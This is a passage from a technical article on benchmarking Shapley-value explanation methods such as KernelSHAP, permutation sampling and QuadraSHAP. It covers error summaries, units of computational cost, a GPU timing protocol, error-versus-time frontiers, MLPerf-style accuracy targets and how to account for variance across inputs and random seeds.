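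Anyone looking for features to remove from a model needs the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. Rank correlation suits this purpose better than top-$k$ overlap, but mean squared error is more informative if many attributions are close to zero.

Comparisons across several models or datasets need a normalised error or R². Otherwise the dataset with the largest outputs determines the average. Napolitano and Cagliero take another route and rescale each method's distance $d_i$ by the best and worst methods in the comparison:

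$$P = 1 - \frac{d_i-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}$$

This gives a convenient number between 0 and 1, but the number depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Three methods with distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 score 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding a fourth method with a distance of 10.1 changes the first three scores to 1, 0.99 and 0.98, though none of those methods has changed. These scores are meaningless outside the comparison that produced them, so papers that use them should print the distances too.

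Some people average attributions over thousands of inputs to see which features a model relies on in general. Random errors largely cancel in the average, but averaging does not reduce a bias that has the same sign for every input. Each feature's average signed error therefore matters most for this use. An unbiased method with a noticeable mean squared error can work better than one with smaller but consistent errors.

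### Summarising over many inputs

Each of these measures describes a single explanation, and a comparison usually covers dozens or hundreds. The mean over inputs is the natural summary for mean squared error, but a few difficult inputs can dominate it. If 99 inputs have an error of 0.01 and one has an error of 10, the mean is about 0.11, which is far from the error on any single input. The median of 0.01 describes a typical input but hides the failure. Reporting the median with a high percentile, or with the share of inputs above a stated tolerance, shows both the typical error and the large ones. Mohammadi and colleagues do something similar when they test how many nodes their method needs. They plot medians with the 10th and 90th percentiles over 100 explanations per setting, and they also give the worst error among all the explanations.

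Normalised errors can mislead when a prediction is close to the average prediction. All its attributions may then be tiny, and dividing by their size can turn a harmless error into a huge ratio. It is safer to add up the squared errors over all inputs and divide once by the sum of the squared reference attributions. Rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap have a related problem, because an input with no important features has no meaningful order to recover.

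The uncertainty in a summary comes from both the choice of inputs and the estimator's random seed. Running an estimator 100 times on a single input doesn't measure how its error varies across inputs, and running it once on each of 100 inputs mixes the two sources. Using several seeds per input separates them. Because some inputs are hard for every method, it is also better to compare methods on the same inputs and average the per-input differences. The uncertainty ranges for two methods' average errors may be wide and overlap even when one method is more accurate on 45 of 50 inputs.

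## How should the cost of an explanation be measured?

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP can approximate Shapley values to any accuracy if they evaluate enough coalitions. An error figure for either method therefore means little without the amount of computation used. Researchers report computation in several units, and a method can look efficient in one and inefficient in another. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) found such disagreements among neural networks in *The Efficiency Misnomer*. A network that reuses the same parameters in every layer did well for its number of parameters but poorly for its amount of arithmetic, and the reverse was true of a network that uses only some of its parameters on each input.

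For explanations, the main units are these:

| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | Does it carry over to other hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions evaluated | How many values of $v$ the estimator uses | The cost of each value and the estimator's own arithmetic | Yes |
| Model evaluations | Runs of the explained model, including those for background rows | The cost of each run, backward passes and the estimator's own arithmetic | Yes |
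| Arithmetic operations | Multiplications and additions in both the model and the estimator | Memory traffic, parallelism and software overhead | The count does, but the running time doesn't follow from it |
| Latency | The wait for one explanation | How many other explanations could run at the same time | No |
| Throughput | Explanations completed per second | How long each user waits | No |
| Peak memory | Whether the job fits on the machine | Running time | Roughly, with the same software and precision |
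| Energy | Electricity used per explanation | Waiting time | No |

### The case for counting coalitions

Many papers on Shapley estimators give every method the same budget of coalitions and compare the errors. Kolpaczki and colleagues justify this by explaining that users have limited time, computing power or money, and that most of it goes on evaluating the value function. Each evaluation means running a complex model or even retraining one on a large dataset, so the estimator's own arithmetic is negligible by comparison.

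A rough calculation supports this for ordinary KernelSHAP. Fitting a regression with $p$ unknowns to $m$ coalitions takes about $mp^2$ multiply-adds. With 20 features and 2,000 coalitions, that is 800,000 multiply-adds, which take 0.08 ms on a processor that does ten billion a second. If the model needs 10 ms per coalition, running it on all 2,000 takes 20 seconds. Halving the number of coalitions would therefore halve the total time, while a faster regression would make no noticeable difference.

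The count is also the same on every machine, and anyone can reproduce it from the code and the random seed. It's the natural unit for the stored games described above, because timing an estimator on them would measure only file lookups and the estimator's own arithmetic, not the model runs that take most of the time in practice.

Papers need to state how they count repeated evaluations. Kolpaczki and colleagues count every access to the value function, even when the same coalition comes up twice. Permutation sampling uses the empty and the full coalition in every ordering, so 25 orderings of 20 features make 525 accesses but involve at most 477 different coalitions. A program that stores earlier values evaluates each coalition only once. The saving is small here, but in the three-feature game the program never needs more than eight evaluations, however many orderings the sampler draws.

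### When coalitions have different prices

Coalition counts are comparable only if evaluating a coalition takes the same amount of computation for each method. The marginal game runs the model once per background row for each coalition, so a paper should also report the number of model evaluations.

The conditional game takes more computation, because evaluating a coalition may require training a model. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes two ways to estimate coalition values by regression. One fits a separate model for every coalition. The other trains a single model to predict the value of any coalition from the present features, zeros for the absent ones, and a list of which are which. With a budget of 1,000 coalitions, the first approach needs 1,000 training runs and the second needs one.

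*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to confounding in causal inference, measures computation by the number of coalitions. It adds that running time also depends on the sample size, the number of covariates, the hardware and the method that turns coalition values into Shapley values.

Two methods from the same library can take very different amounts of time even when set to use the same number of samples. Mohammadi and colleagues ran KernelSHAP and SamplingSHAP, both from the SHAP library, on four text classifiers, with 30 background texts and 1,000 samples for both. On every dataset, KernelSHAP's median time per text was about 8 to 12 times SamplingSHAP's. This may be partly due to the regression it fits and partly due to the background texts, since KernelSHAP averages the model's output over all 30 for each coalition, whereas a sampler can draw one at random each time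 and still be right on average.

### When the estimator's own work matters

The total time for one explanation is roughly $T = mc + a$, where $m$ is the number of coalitions, $c$ is the time to evaluate one, and $a$ is the time taken by the estimator's other computation. The argument for counting coalitions depends on $a$ being small compared with $mc$, which is not the case if the model is very fast or the estimator does a lot of other computation.

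*PolySHAP* (2026) extends KernelSHAP by adding regression variables for groups of interacting features, and its running times show both situations. For a vision transformer (a large neural network for images), model calls took up most of the running time, consistent with the fixed-budget argument. For a tree ensemble where each coalition took a single pass through the trees, the running time depended on the number of regression variables, particularly with many features.

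With 100 features and 10,000 coalitions, for example, ordinary KernelSHAP has 100 regression variables. Adding one for every pair of features raises the number to 5,050. By the $mp^2$ rule, at the same processor speed as before, the first regression takes 0.01 seconds and the second takes 25.5 seconds.

| Time per coalition | Total without pairs | Total with pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 ms | 0.02 s | 25.5 s | about 1,300 |
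| 1 ms | 10.0 s | 35.5 s | 3.5 |
| 10 ms | 100.0 s | 125.5 s | 1.25 |
| 100 ms | 1,000.0 s | 1,025.5 s | 1.03 |

Both methods have the same budget in every row. The pairs add almost no time to explaining a slow neural network, but they make explaining a fast tree model over a thousand times slower.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reports running times assuming 0, 1, 10 or 100 ms per model evaluation. Its estimator, ProxySHAP, was faster than a rival, ProxySPEX, when evaluations took no time, and the difference shrank as evaluations became slower. This is a good way to report results because readers can look at the case closest to their own model. But it assumes that 1,000 evaluations take 1,000 times as long as one, which is often wrong on a GPU.

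Extra computation by the estimator can be worthwhile. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) compares its method, OddSHAP, with LeverageSHAP, a regression estimator that includes no interactions. Adding roughly 1,000 interactions cut the mean squared error at least sixfold in all the games plotted, and 62-fold in one. Both methods used 10,000 coalitions, so counting only coalitions would miss the extra computation. By the $mp^2$ rule, a regression with 1,000 variables would take about 1 second, compared with 10 seconds to evaluate the coalitions at the 1 ms each that the paper assumes. With 5,000 variables, the most that the paper tried, the regression would take about 25 seconds, longer than the model evaluations.

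*ShaplEIG* (2026) and *ShapleyOG* (2026) describe a wider family of estimators that includes KernelSHAP and OddSHAP. These estimators fit a surrogate, a simpler model of the value function, to the coalitions evaluated so far and return the surrogate's Shapley values. For a linear surrogate, these are its coefficients. Tree ensembles and Gaussian processes (which predict a new coalition's value from its similarity to those already evaluated) can fit the value function more closely, but they need special algorithms to extract the Shapley values. Fitting a standard Gaussian process also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of coalitions. Doubling that number doubles the time spent running the model being explained, but multiplies the fitting time by eight.

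The number of coalitions also doesn't show whether they can be evaluated in parallel. KernelSHAP can choose all its coalitions in advance and send them to a GPU at once. Adaptive estimators, such as the one in *ShapleyOG*, use earlier results to choose which coalitions to evaluate next, so they have to wait for those results. Suppose a GPU takes 10 ms for any batch of up to 1,000 coalitions. Evaluating 1,000 coalitions would then take 10 ms in one batch and 10 seconds one at a time.

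### Gradient methods and arithmetic operations

TreeSHAP and Integrated Gradients don't evaluate coalitions, so their computation has to be measured in another unit. Each step of Integrated Gradients runs the network forward and then backward to get the gradient. The backward pass usually takes one to two times as much computation as the forward pass, depending on whether the software also computes gradients for the network's parameters, which the explanation doesn't need. Fifty steps therefore take about as much computation as 100 to 150 ordinary model evaluations. A paper that reports "50 model calls" for Integrated Gradients and 150 for KernelSHAP may be comparing two methods that take equally long.

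Forward passes, backward passes and regressions all consist of arithmetic operations, so counting these operations seems to provide a common unit for comparing them. Researchers usually calculate the number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, from the network's design rather than measuring it on a machine. But some papers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, so the totals for identical methods can differ by a factor of two.

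More importantly, fewer operations don't always take less time. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer vision transformer with a wider one of similar FLOPs. The wider network was less accurate for its FLOPs but not necessarily slower, because more of its operations could run in parallel. They also cite work on splitting large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which can remove 75% of a network's operations and still make it slower on a GPU, because the software handles one large multiplication better than several small ones. The survey *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) adds that FLOPs don't count the time spent moving data to and from memory. *The Framework Tax* (2023) finds that operation counts often fail to predict the actual speed of language models.

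FLOPs are a better measure within a single family of models than across families. Dehghani and colleagues varied the size of the image patches that a vision transformer processes, which changed its FLOPs by a factor of 84 and its time per image by a factor of 65. They observe that most efficiency measures correlate when the models are variants of one design. The same should hold for explainers. Comparing KernelSHAP at 1,000 and 2,000 coalitions gives much the same result in any unit. The unit matters more when comparing KernelSHAP with TreeSHAP, because a decision tree mostly compares numbers with thresholds, so its FLOPs are close to zero however long it takes.

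### Latency and throughput

Suppose an explainer takes 5 ms to explain one applicant's credit score. At one applicant at a time, it completes 200 explanations a second. It takes 64 ms to explain a batch of 256 applicants' scores, which makes 4,000 a second. Dividing 64 ms by 256 gives 0.25 ms per explanation, but each applicant in the batch waits the full 64 ms, almost 13 times the 5 ms needed to explain one score alone.

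The wait is longer still if the batch has to fill up first. If 1,000 requests arrive every second at even intervals, the first applicant in a batch of 256 waits 255 ms for the others to arrive and 64 ms for the computation, or 319 ms in total. Explaining applicants one at a time would be too slow, because only 200 could be explained each second. A batch of 32 is a sensible compromise. If computing time rises linearly between the two measurements, this batch takes about 12 ms. That allows about 2,600 explanations a second, enough to keep up, and the longest wait is about 43 ms.

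Whether latency or throughput is the better measure depends on the use. A bank clerk with an applicant at the desk needs low latency, while an auditor explaining ten million old decisions overnight needs high throughput and doesn't care when any particular explanation arrives.

"Batch size" can mean either the number of inputs explained in one call or the number of coalitions the model evaluates together. KernelSHAP creates thousands of model inputs for each explanation, which may be enough to keep a GPU busy, so explaining several applicants together may gain little. An amortized explainer needs only one pass per applicant and leaves most of a GPU idle unless it explains many at once. Measuring both methods on one applicant at a time gives the correct latency for each but can greatly understate the amortized explainer's throughput, so a paper should report both batch sizes.

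### Memory and energy

Peak memory limits batch size. In the marginal game, 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows make 200,000 model inputs. If each has 1,000 features stored in four bytes, the inputs alone take 800 megabytes. The regression with all pairs of 100 features needs a table of 10,000 by 5,050 numbers, which takes 404 megabytes at eight bytes each. Processing such tables in blocks, as Mohammadi and colleagues do with the factors of their product games, reduces peak memory but may slow the calculation. Gradient methods need extra memory because the backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass.

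According to the survey on design automation, a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its memory use because some systems keep only the parameters currently in use in memory. Memory use also depends on the hardware. Dehghani and colleagues describe a processor that pads the length of its inputs to a multiple of 128, which can increase the memory a vision transformer needs by up to 50%.

Energy is average power multiplied by time. Suppose the GPU in the credit example draws 150 watts when it explains one applicant and 300 watts when it explains 256. One explanation by itself uses 0.75 joules. The batch uses 19.2 joules, or 0.075 per explanation, so batching cuts the energy tenfold but makes each applicant wait longer. A power reading from the GPU leaves out the rest of the computer, which can matter when a method runs mostly on the main processor, so researchers need to state which components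 their energy figures include.

### A timing protocol

Running time is the most useful measure for someone who has to run an explainer, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2015) notes that most papers in high-performance computing report that a new technique improves performance. A 10% improvement doesn't show that a technique is faster if two runs of the same program differ by 15%.

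Mohammadi and colleagues describe in detail how they timed GPU explainers. *Temporal Persistence for Stylized Rendering* (2026), a computer-graphics paper, has a stricter protocol for repetition. The steps below draw on both.

1. Name the processor, the GPU, the number of threads, the numerical precision and the library versions. Mohammadi and colleagues used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, limited the numerical libraries on the main processor to one thread and identified the exact version of their own code. Run every method on the same device if possible. In their comparison on text classifiers, QuadraSHAP ran on a GPU in 32-bit precision while KernelSHAP and SamplingSHAP ran on a CPU, so some of QuadraSHAP's advantage in speed may come from the hardware.

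2. Decide what the clock covers, and say so. Mohammadi and colleagues timed the complete call that a user would make, but excluded training the model, converting it and constructing the explainer. This boundary affects the result. Their tree explainer prepares its data once and keeps it on the GPU, while one of its competitors rebuilds and transfers its data in every call. Their timing is fair for a bank that explains thousands of decisions with one model, but it flatters their method for somebody who wants a single explanation. The safest course is to report model loading, data transfer and set-up cost separately. For amortized explainers, set-up cost includes training.

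3. Warm up. The first call often includes compiling code and reserving memory, which later calls avoid. SHAP's *Benchmark XGBoost explanations*, a notebook that compares explainers on both error and computing time, runs each of them once before the measured run for this reason. Mohammadi and colleagues made three warm-up calls. They also gave every timed call a fresh copy of its input and cached no explanations, since otherwise a method could simply return a saved answer. If users will mostly make single calls in a newly started program, report the first call as well.

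4. Wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. A program usually hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting. If the handover takes 0.2 ms and the calculation takes 40 ms, a careless measurement gives 0.2 ms. The program should also wait before starting the clock, so that work left over from the previous call doesn't count. *Temporal Persistence for Stylized Rendering* uses timestamps recorded on the GPU instead. These are good for isolating one stage of the work, but they miss whatever happens on the main processor, so they don't give the latency that a user experiences.

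5. Fix the batch size or measure several, and state whether the time is for a batch or for one explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues used batches of 1, 10 and 64 and reported the time for the whole batch. A reader who mistook a batch of 64 for a single explanation would underestimate the throughput 64 times.

6. Keep other work out of the timed run. Calculating the error or copying results for later analysis takes time too. The graphics paper measures accuracy in separate runs. In a comparison of explainers, the separate runs should use the same settings and random seeds, so that the error and the time belong to the same explanations.

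7. Vary the order of the methods. A processor may slow down as it heats up, which penalises whichever method runs last. The graphics paper rotates four methods through five different orders. One of the four does nothing, which shows how much time the measurement itself adds. In this case it was too little for the timer to detect.

8. Repeat the measurement in separate runs of the program, and report the median and the spread. If five calls take 10.1, 10.2, 10.2, 10.3 and 48 ms, the mean is 17.8 ms, which describes none of them, while the median is 10.2 ms. The slow call still matters to the user who had to wait for it, so a service that promises quick answers should also report a high percentile, such as the 99th.

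Repeated calls within one run of a program are not independent, because they share memory layout, temperature and background activity. A thousand calls in one run can agree closely and still differ from the next run. The graphics paper therefore runs the program five separate times, takes the median of each run, and reports the median of those five medians with their range. If the runs are independent, the range misses the true median only when all five results fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. With three runs, the probability is 25%. The SHAP notebook runs each explainer only once after the warm-up, so its computing times have no measure of spread, and small differences between them may be due to chance.

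Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure of cost and limiting any claim about efficiency to the set-up tested. For an explainer, a paper should report at least the number of coalitions and model evaluations, the latency for one input, the throughput at a stated batch size, and the time spent outside the model. Readers whose model is ten times slower need the time spent outside the model to estimate their own waiting time from $T = mc + a$, because only the rest of the total grows tenfold.

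## How are speed and accuracy combined in one fair comparison?

A fair comparison of explanation methods changes only the method. In each test of QuadraSHAP, Mohammadi and colleagues had every method explain the same value function for the same fitted model and inputs. The methods were therefore estimating the same Shapley values and could differ only in accuracy and running time.

The protocol also measures speed by the time of the complete call and accuracy by the maximum error over the features. Some of the tree ensembles were too large for a separate reference, so Mohammadi and colleagues checked only the efficiency violation for those. This check can expose a faulty method but can't show that a method is accurate.

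### What has to be equal

Keeping the fitted model the same can be difficult because converting it for different software can change it slightly. One of QuadraSHAP's competitors, Quadrature-TreeSHAP, runs inside XGBoost, a library for tree ensembles that stores numbers in single precision. Converting the trees to XGBoost's format changed their predictions by up to $9.35\times10^{-7}$, and Quadrature-TreeSHAP's attributions differed from the exact ones by up to $1.79\times10^{-6}$. Mohammadi and colleagues put these differences down to precision, not to a different game. With an error target of $10^{-6}$, Quadrature-TreeSHAP would have failed because of its number format.

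The methods should all use the same value function, and this is easy to get wrong. SHAP's benchmark notebook gives background rows to its exact and permutation explainers but not to TreeSHAP, which instead uses counts of the training samples that reached each branch. The notebook then scores all of them with the background rows, so TreeSHAP's score includes the difference between the two value functions. The output scale has to match for the same reason.

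Differences in hardware can produce large speed ratios. Mohammadi and colleagues found that QuadraSHAP on a GPU was between 10 and 3,579 times faster than TreeGrad-Shap, a Python program that explains one input at a time on an ordinary processor. They warn against treating these ratios as a difference between the algorithms, because the devices, programming languages and batching also differed.

Equal tuning effort is the hardest condition to meet. Researchers know their own method best and may be tempted to tune it carefully while running competitors with default settings. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for every method, or spend the same time tuning each one, and to choose the settings using inputs excluded from the reported results. Suppose a method has 20 equally accurate settings, and each measured error is off by about 10% through chance. The lowest measured error of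 the 20 will be about 19% too low, an advantage that a competitor tested at one setting doesn't get.

Even when all these conditions hold, the comparison is between programs rather than algorithms. Quadrature-TreeSHAP and QuadraSHAP evaluate essentially the same formula for trees, but QuadraSHAP was faster in 17 of 18 combinations of model and batch size. When Mohammadi and colleagues set both to use eight quadrature nodes, QuadraSHAP was still faster in 16 of the 18 and about five times faster on average, so most of its advantage came from how its program uses the GPU. This distinction matters more to someone deciding which algorithm to develop further than to someone choosing software.

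### Error–cost curves

Most estimators can run with a small or large budget, so a single pair of numbers for error and time describes only one setting. SHAP's notebook reports one pair for each explainer. If one explainer is slower and more accurate, a reader can't tell whether it would still be more accurate if it stopped earlier.

To compare methods fairly, a researcher can plot each method's error against its running time. The researcher runs each method with budgets of, say, 100, 200, 400 and 800 coalitions and records the error and time for each budget. Logarithmic axes work best because both quantities usually cover several orders of magnitude.

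Readers can use the curves to compare methods at equal time or at equal error. A bank clerk who can wait 50 ms needs the method that is most accurate after 50 ms. A bank that can tolerate an error of one point in each attribution needs the method that reaches that error soonest.

The curves also show which settings nobody should use. One setting beats another if it is at least as fast and as accurate, and strictly better on one of the two. The settings that no other setting beats form the Pareto frontier. Every user should choose from the frontier, but the best setting depends on how much time and error they can accept.

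Researchers in nearest-neighbour search have worked this way for years. They look for the items in a large collection that are most similar to a query, such as the ten photographs most like a given one. Exact search is slow when the data have many dimensions, so most programs return approximate answers. *ANN-Benchmarks* (Aumüller, Bernhardsson and Faithfull, 2018) describes a tool that plots recall, the fraction of the true nearest neighbours that a program finds, against the number of queries it answers per second. The tool tests many parameter settings for each program and plots only the program's frontier.

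Several of its rules would suit explainers:

- The tool does all the timing and scoring itself, so no program reports its own accuracy. It also saves the answers, so researchers can add a new accuracy measure without running everything again.
- Each program runs on a single processor thread by default. Results for queries sent in batches, where a program may use the whole machine, go in separate plots.
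- Set-up cost has its own comparison. On a collection of word vectors, a graph-based program called HNSW answered queries fastest, but it took almost five hours to build an index with a recall of at least 0.9. Another program, FAISS-IVF, took about two seconds. Trained explainers raise the same issue.
- The results are about implementations. A different implementation of HNSW built an index with a recall of 0.9 in 1,700 seconds.

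The curves in Aumüller and colleagues' paper also show details that a single score would hide. HNSW did very well on most datasets, but on an artificial one no tested setting got its recall above 0.86. The accuracy measure mattered as well. When the tool counted an item as correct if its distance was within 10% of the true neighbours' distance, almost all programs scored close to perfect at almost every setting, so the measure could not separate them.

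ANN-Benchmarks has since compared more than 30 algorithms, according to *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026). Its success has had the side effect of encouraging developers to design for recall. *ANN Search* (2026) describes recall as the target that has shaped search methods, with programs tuned to reach set thresholds. A popular benchmark for explainers could likewise lead developers to tune their methods to whichever error measure it adopts.

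### When one number is enough

For unbiased samplers, a simple rule makes most of the curve unnecessary. Suppose an estimator averages independent samples, each with the correct expected value, a variance of $s^2$ and a running time of $t$. In permutation sampling, each sample is one random ordering of the features, and $s^2$ is the variance averaged across features, which is 3.5 in the three-feature game.

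The mean squared error after $n$ samples is $s^2/n$. In a total time $T$, the estimator can draw $n = T/t$ samples, so

$$\text{error after time } T = \frac{s^2}{T/t} = \frac{s^2t}{T}$$

Conversely, reaching an error of $e$ takes time $s^2t/e$. In both formulas, the estimator with the smaller $s^2t$ is better. Reducing the variance per sample is only worthwhile if the time per sample grows by a smaller factor than the variance falls.

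Take two samplers, P and Q:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per sample, $s^2$ | 4 | 1 |
| Time per sample, $t$ | 1 ms | 6 ms |
| Product, $s^2t$ | 4 | 6 |
| Error after 60 samples | 0.067 | 0.017 |
| Error after 60 ms | 0.067 | 0.1 |
| Time to reach an error of 0.01 | 400 ms | 600 ms |

Q has a quarter of P's error when both draw the same number of samples, but 1.5 times P's error when both run for the same time, because P draws six samples in the time Q takes to draw one. Readers whose samples take this long would therefore choose the wrong method from a plot of error against the number of samples.

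The ratio of 1.5 applies to mean squared error. Q's root mean squared error at equal time is only $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$ times P's, although Q still needs 1.5 times as long to reach any given target. Anyone who calls one method "1.5 times better" therefore has to specify whether they mean time, squared error or its square root.

The same rule applies to antithetic sampling. A pair of orderings takes $2t$. If the two results have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance $s^2(1+\rho)/2$, so the product of time and variance is $s^2t(1+\rho)$. Pairing therefore helps whenever $\rho$ is negative. In the three-feature game $\rho$ is −1, so any single pair gives the exact answer.

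Mohammadi and colleagues' tests on text classifiers, described above, look like a real case of P and Q. With equal numbers of samples, KernelSHAP was more accurate than SamplingSHAP on 61 of 80 texts. On film reviews, its median error was 0.097, against 0.129 for SamplingSHAP, but it took 9.07 seconds and SamplingSHAP took 0.85. Squaring the errors and multiplying by the times gives 0.085 for KernelSHAP and 0.014 for SamplingSHAP, so SamplingSHAP would probably be more accurate at equal time. Its product is also lower on the other three datasets. This is an extrapolation, and the rule may not hold after so few samples, when both methods were still very inaccurate, with typical errors of 26% and 54% of the largest attribution on the film reviews. A longer run of SamplingSHAP would show whether it is more accurate at equal time.

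A researcher can check the rule by multiplying the mean squared error by the time at several budgets. If the product stays roughly constant, the rule holds and the product alone describes the sampler. On logarithmic axes, the sampler's curve of error against time is a straight line with a slope of −1, and two such lines never cross.

The product of time and error is not constant if each explanation also needs some fixed preparation. If P needs 200 ms of preparation, it takes $200 + 4/e$ milliseconds to reach an error of $e$, while Q takes $6/e$. Both take 600 ms to reach an error of 0.01. Q is faster for looser targets and P for stricter ones.

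### Why an error floor defeats a single score

A hypothetical third method, F, takes 2 ms and has an error of 0.01. It might be an amortized explainer, which cannot use more time to reduce its error, so its error floor is 0.01.

| Target error | Time for P | Time for Q | Time for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 ms | 6 ms | 2 ms |
| 0.1 | 40 ms | 60 ms | 2 ms |
| 0.01 | 400 ms | 600 ms | 2 ms |
| 0.005 | 800 ms | 1,200 ms | never |
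| 0.001 | 4,000 ms | 6,000 ms | never |

No single speed ratio describes F and P, because the ratio depends on the target. F is twice as fast as P if the target is 1 and 200 times as fast if the target is 0.01, but F can't meet a target of 0.005.

Multiplying error by time doesn't give a fair comparison. P scores 4 at every budget and F scores 0.02, so F looks 200 times better even to a user who needs an error of 0.001. A weighted sum of error and time requires choosing weights, and a clerk and an auditor would choose very different ones.

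The frontier is more useful. P is on it at 1 ms, because F hasn't finished by then. From 2 ms to 400 ms F is the best choice, and beyond 400 ms P is. Q is never on it, because P is always more accurate in the same time. It would also make sense to use F for most applicants and run P only when an explanation has to be very accurate.

Samplers with a small bias also have an error floor. Their mean squared error is $b^2 + s^2t/T$, where $b^2$ is the squared bias averaged over the features, and more time reduces only the second term. With $b^2 = 0.01$ and $s^2t = 1$, such a sampler is more accurate than P until 300 ms, when both have an error of 0.013, and less accurate after that. Comparisons at 100 ms and 1,000 ms would therefore have different winners, and readers would need the curves to see why.

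### Fixing the accuracy in advance

Another way to avoid a combined score is to set an accuracy target and compare only the speed of the methods that meet it. QuadraSHAP makes this easy because it works to a preset tolerance. On the brain-tumour model with 396,065 features, a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ cut the time per explanation from about five minutes to 0.36 seconds, a factor of over 860. Both timings used the same GPU, model, patients and background rows, so only the tolerance changed. They exclude the time to construct the quadrature rule and cover only five patients.

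Loosening the tolerance further to 0.1 saved almost no time; QuadraSHAP took 0.35 seconds. The error bound shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each extra node, so a guarantee 100,000 times stricter needed only about four more nodes. An ordinary random sampler would need about ten billion times as many samples to reduce its typical error by the same factor. QuadraSHAP's error therefore falls very steeply as computing time increases, and the $s^2t$ rule doesn't apply to it.

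The time to reach a target also depends on how the user knows when to stop. Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish between the number of nodes that were enough, found by comparing with exact values, and the number that their error bound required in advance. For logistic regression with 1,000 features and a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the medians were 10 and 43. A user would need the exact values to know that 10 nodes were enough, so a fair comparison uses the time for 43.

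A user of permutation sampling might stop when the estimated standard errors fall below a threshold. The benchmark should also apply that stopping rule to samplers, count the time spent checking it, and report how often the explanations actually met the target. Estimated standard errors are noisy, so some runs will stop too early.

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark for the speed of systems that run trained neural networks, sets fixed accuracy targets for a whole industry. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes its original rules. For one image-classification task, the reference model gets 76.46% of images right. An entry has to get at least 75.70% right, and entries that do are compared only on speed. The load generator, which sends the queries, has one mode for checking accuracy on the full dataset and another for measuring speed, and an entry needs valid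 results from both.

Reddi and colleagues explain that the right trade-off depends on the application. Losing 1% of accuracy to halve the cost is sensible for recognising photographs of cats but risky for detecting pedestrians. The accuracy target for explanations must likewise depend on how they will be used. An error of 0.01 may be fine for a chart of the main factors in a credit score, but not for exact figures that a bank has to defend.

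MLPerf also has two divisions. In the closed division, entrants must use an equivalent of the same model and may not retrain it. *Benchmark Suite Results*, published by MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, calls this an "apples-to-apples" comparison. In the open division, entrants may change the model and the accuracy target, but their results are generally not comparable with one another. A benchmark for explainers could likewise have a closed division that ranks estimators of the same game's Shapley values. Its open division would list methods that compute something else, such as Integrated Gradients, without ranking them by their distance from those values.

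Speed itself has a different definition in each of MLPerf's four scenarios:

| Scenario | What the system receives | What counts as speed | A similar use of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One query after another | 90th-percentile latency | A clerk with one applicant at a time |
| Multistream | Several inputs together at fixed intervals | Number of inputs per query it can keep up with | Explaining readings from several sensors |
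| Server | Queries at random times | Queries per second within a latency limit | A public website |
| Offline | All inputs at once | Throughput | An overnight audit |

The server scenario combines latency and throughput in one result without assigning a weight to each. The result is the highest query rate at which the system still meets a latency limit. For the heavier image-classification task, the limit was 15 ms, and no more than 1% of queries could exceed it. A system does badly if it answers quickly only when idle or if it waits to fill large batches.

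MLPerf is still in use. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that performance has grown by a factor of 5.58 since version 4.0, and attributes this to better hardware, better software and a four-bit number format. This figure is useful to buyers, but it doesn't show researchers how much each change contributed.

A fixed target gives entrants no credit for exceeding it, and moving it slightly can change the winner. F, for example, wins easily at a target of 0.01 but is disqualified at 0.009. Curves avoid these problems, so the best approach is to publish the whole curve and then give the times for two or three targets justified by the intended use.

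### How certain is the difference?

Inputs and random seeds both add uncertainty to an average error, but extra runs don't reduce the two equally. Suppose a researcher tests an estimator on $n$ inputs with $r$ independent seeds each. If $B$ is the variance of the expected error between inputs and $W$ is the variance between seeds on one input, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nr}$$

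Extra seeds reduce only the second term. With $B = 9$ and $W = 4$, running 50 inputs once each gives a variance of 0.26, while running 10 inputs five times each gives 0.98. Both designs take 50 runs, but the first is much more precise. However, it needs more reference values, which can take far longer to compute than the explanations under test.

When the reference for one input takes $c$ times as long as one test run, the best number of seeds per input is about $\sqrt{cW/B}$. If the reference takes 100 times as long, the best number is $\sqrt{100 \times 4/9} \approx 6.7$, or about seven. If exact values come from a file of stored games, the reference takes almost no time and one seed per input is most efficient. The researcher still needs at least two seeds on some inputs to estimate $W$.

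Whatever the numbers, every method should explain the same inputs, and every run, including the reference, needs its own seed.

Training the model adds a third source of variation. In their tests of node counts, Mohammadi and colleagues trained each type of model five times and explained 20 inputs with each version. They note that the percentile range in their plots shows how much explanations differ and is not a confidence interval for the average. Collecting more explanations would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not narrow the range.

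The interval comes from the bootstrap, which resamples the results many times to see how much a summary changes. The resampling uses the five trained models rather than the 100 explanations, because explanations of one model resemble each other and are not independent. For logistic regression, the number of nodes required rose by 37.7 on average between 50 and 1,000 features, with a 95% interval from 36.7 to 38.9. Intervals from only five models tend to be too narrow, but this rise is so large that it hardly matters.

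The arithmetic mean of speed ratios depends on which method is the baseline. Suppose method A takes 2, 4 and 8 times as long as method B on three inputs. With B as the baseline, A takes 4.67 times as long on average. With A as the baseline, the ratios are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which average 0.29, so A seems to take only 3.43 times as long. The geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three ratios) is 4 with B as the baseline and 1/4 with A as the baseline, so A takes 4 times as long either way.

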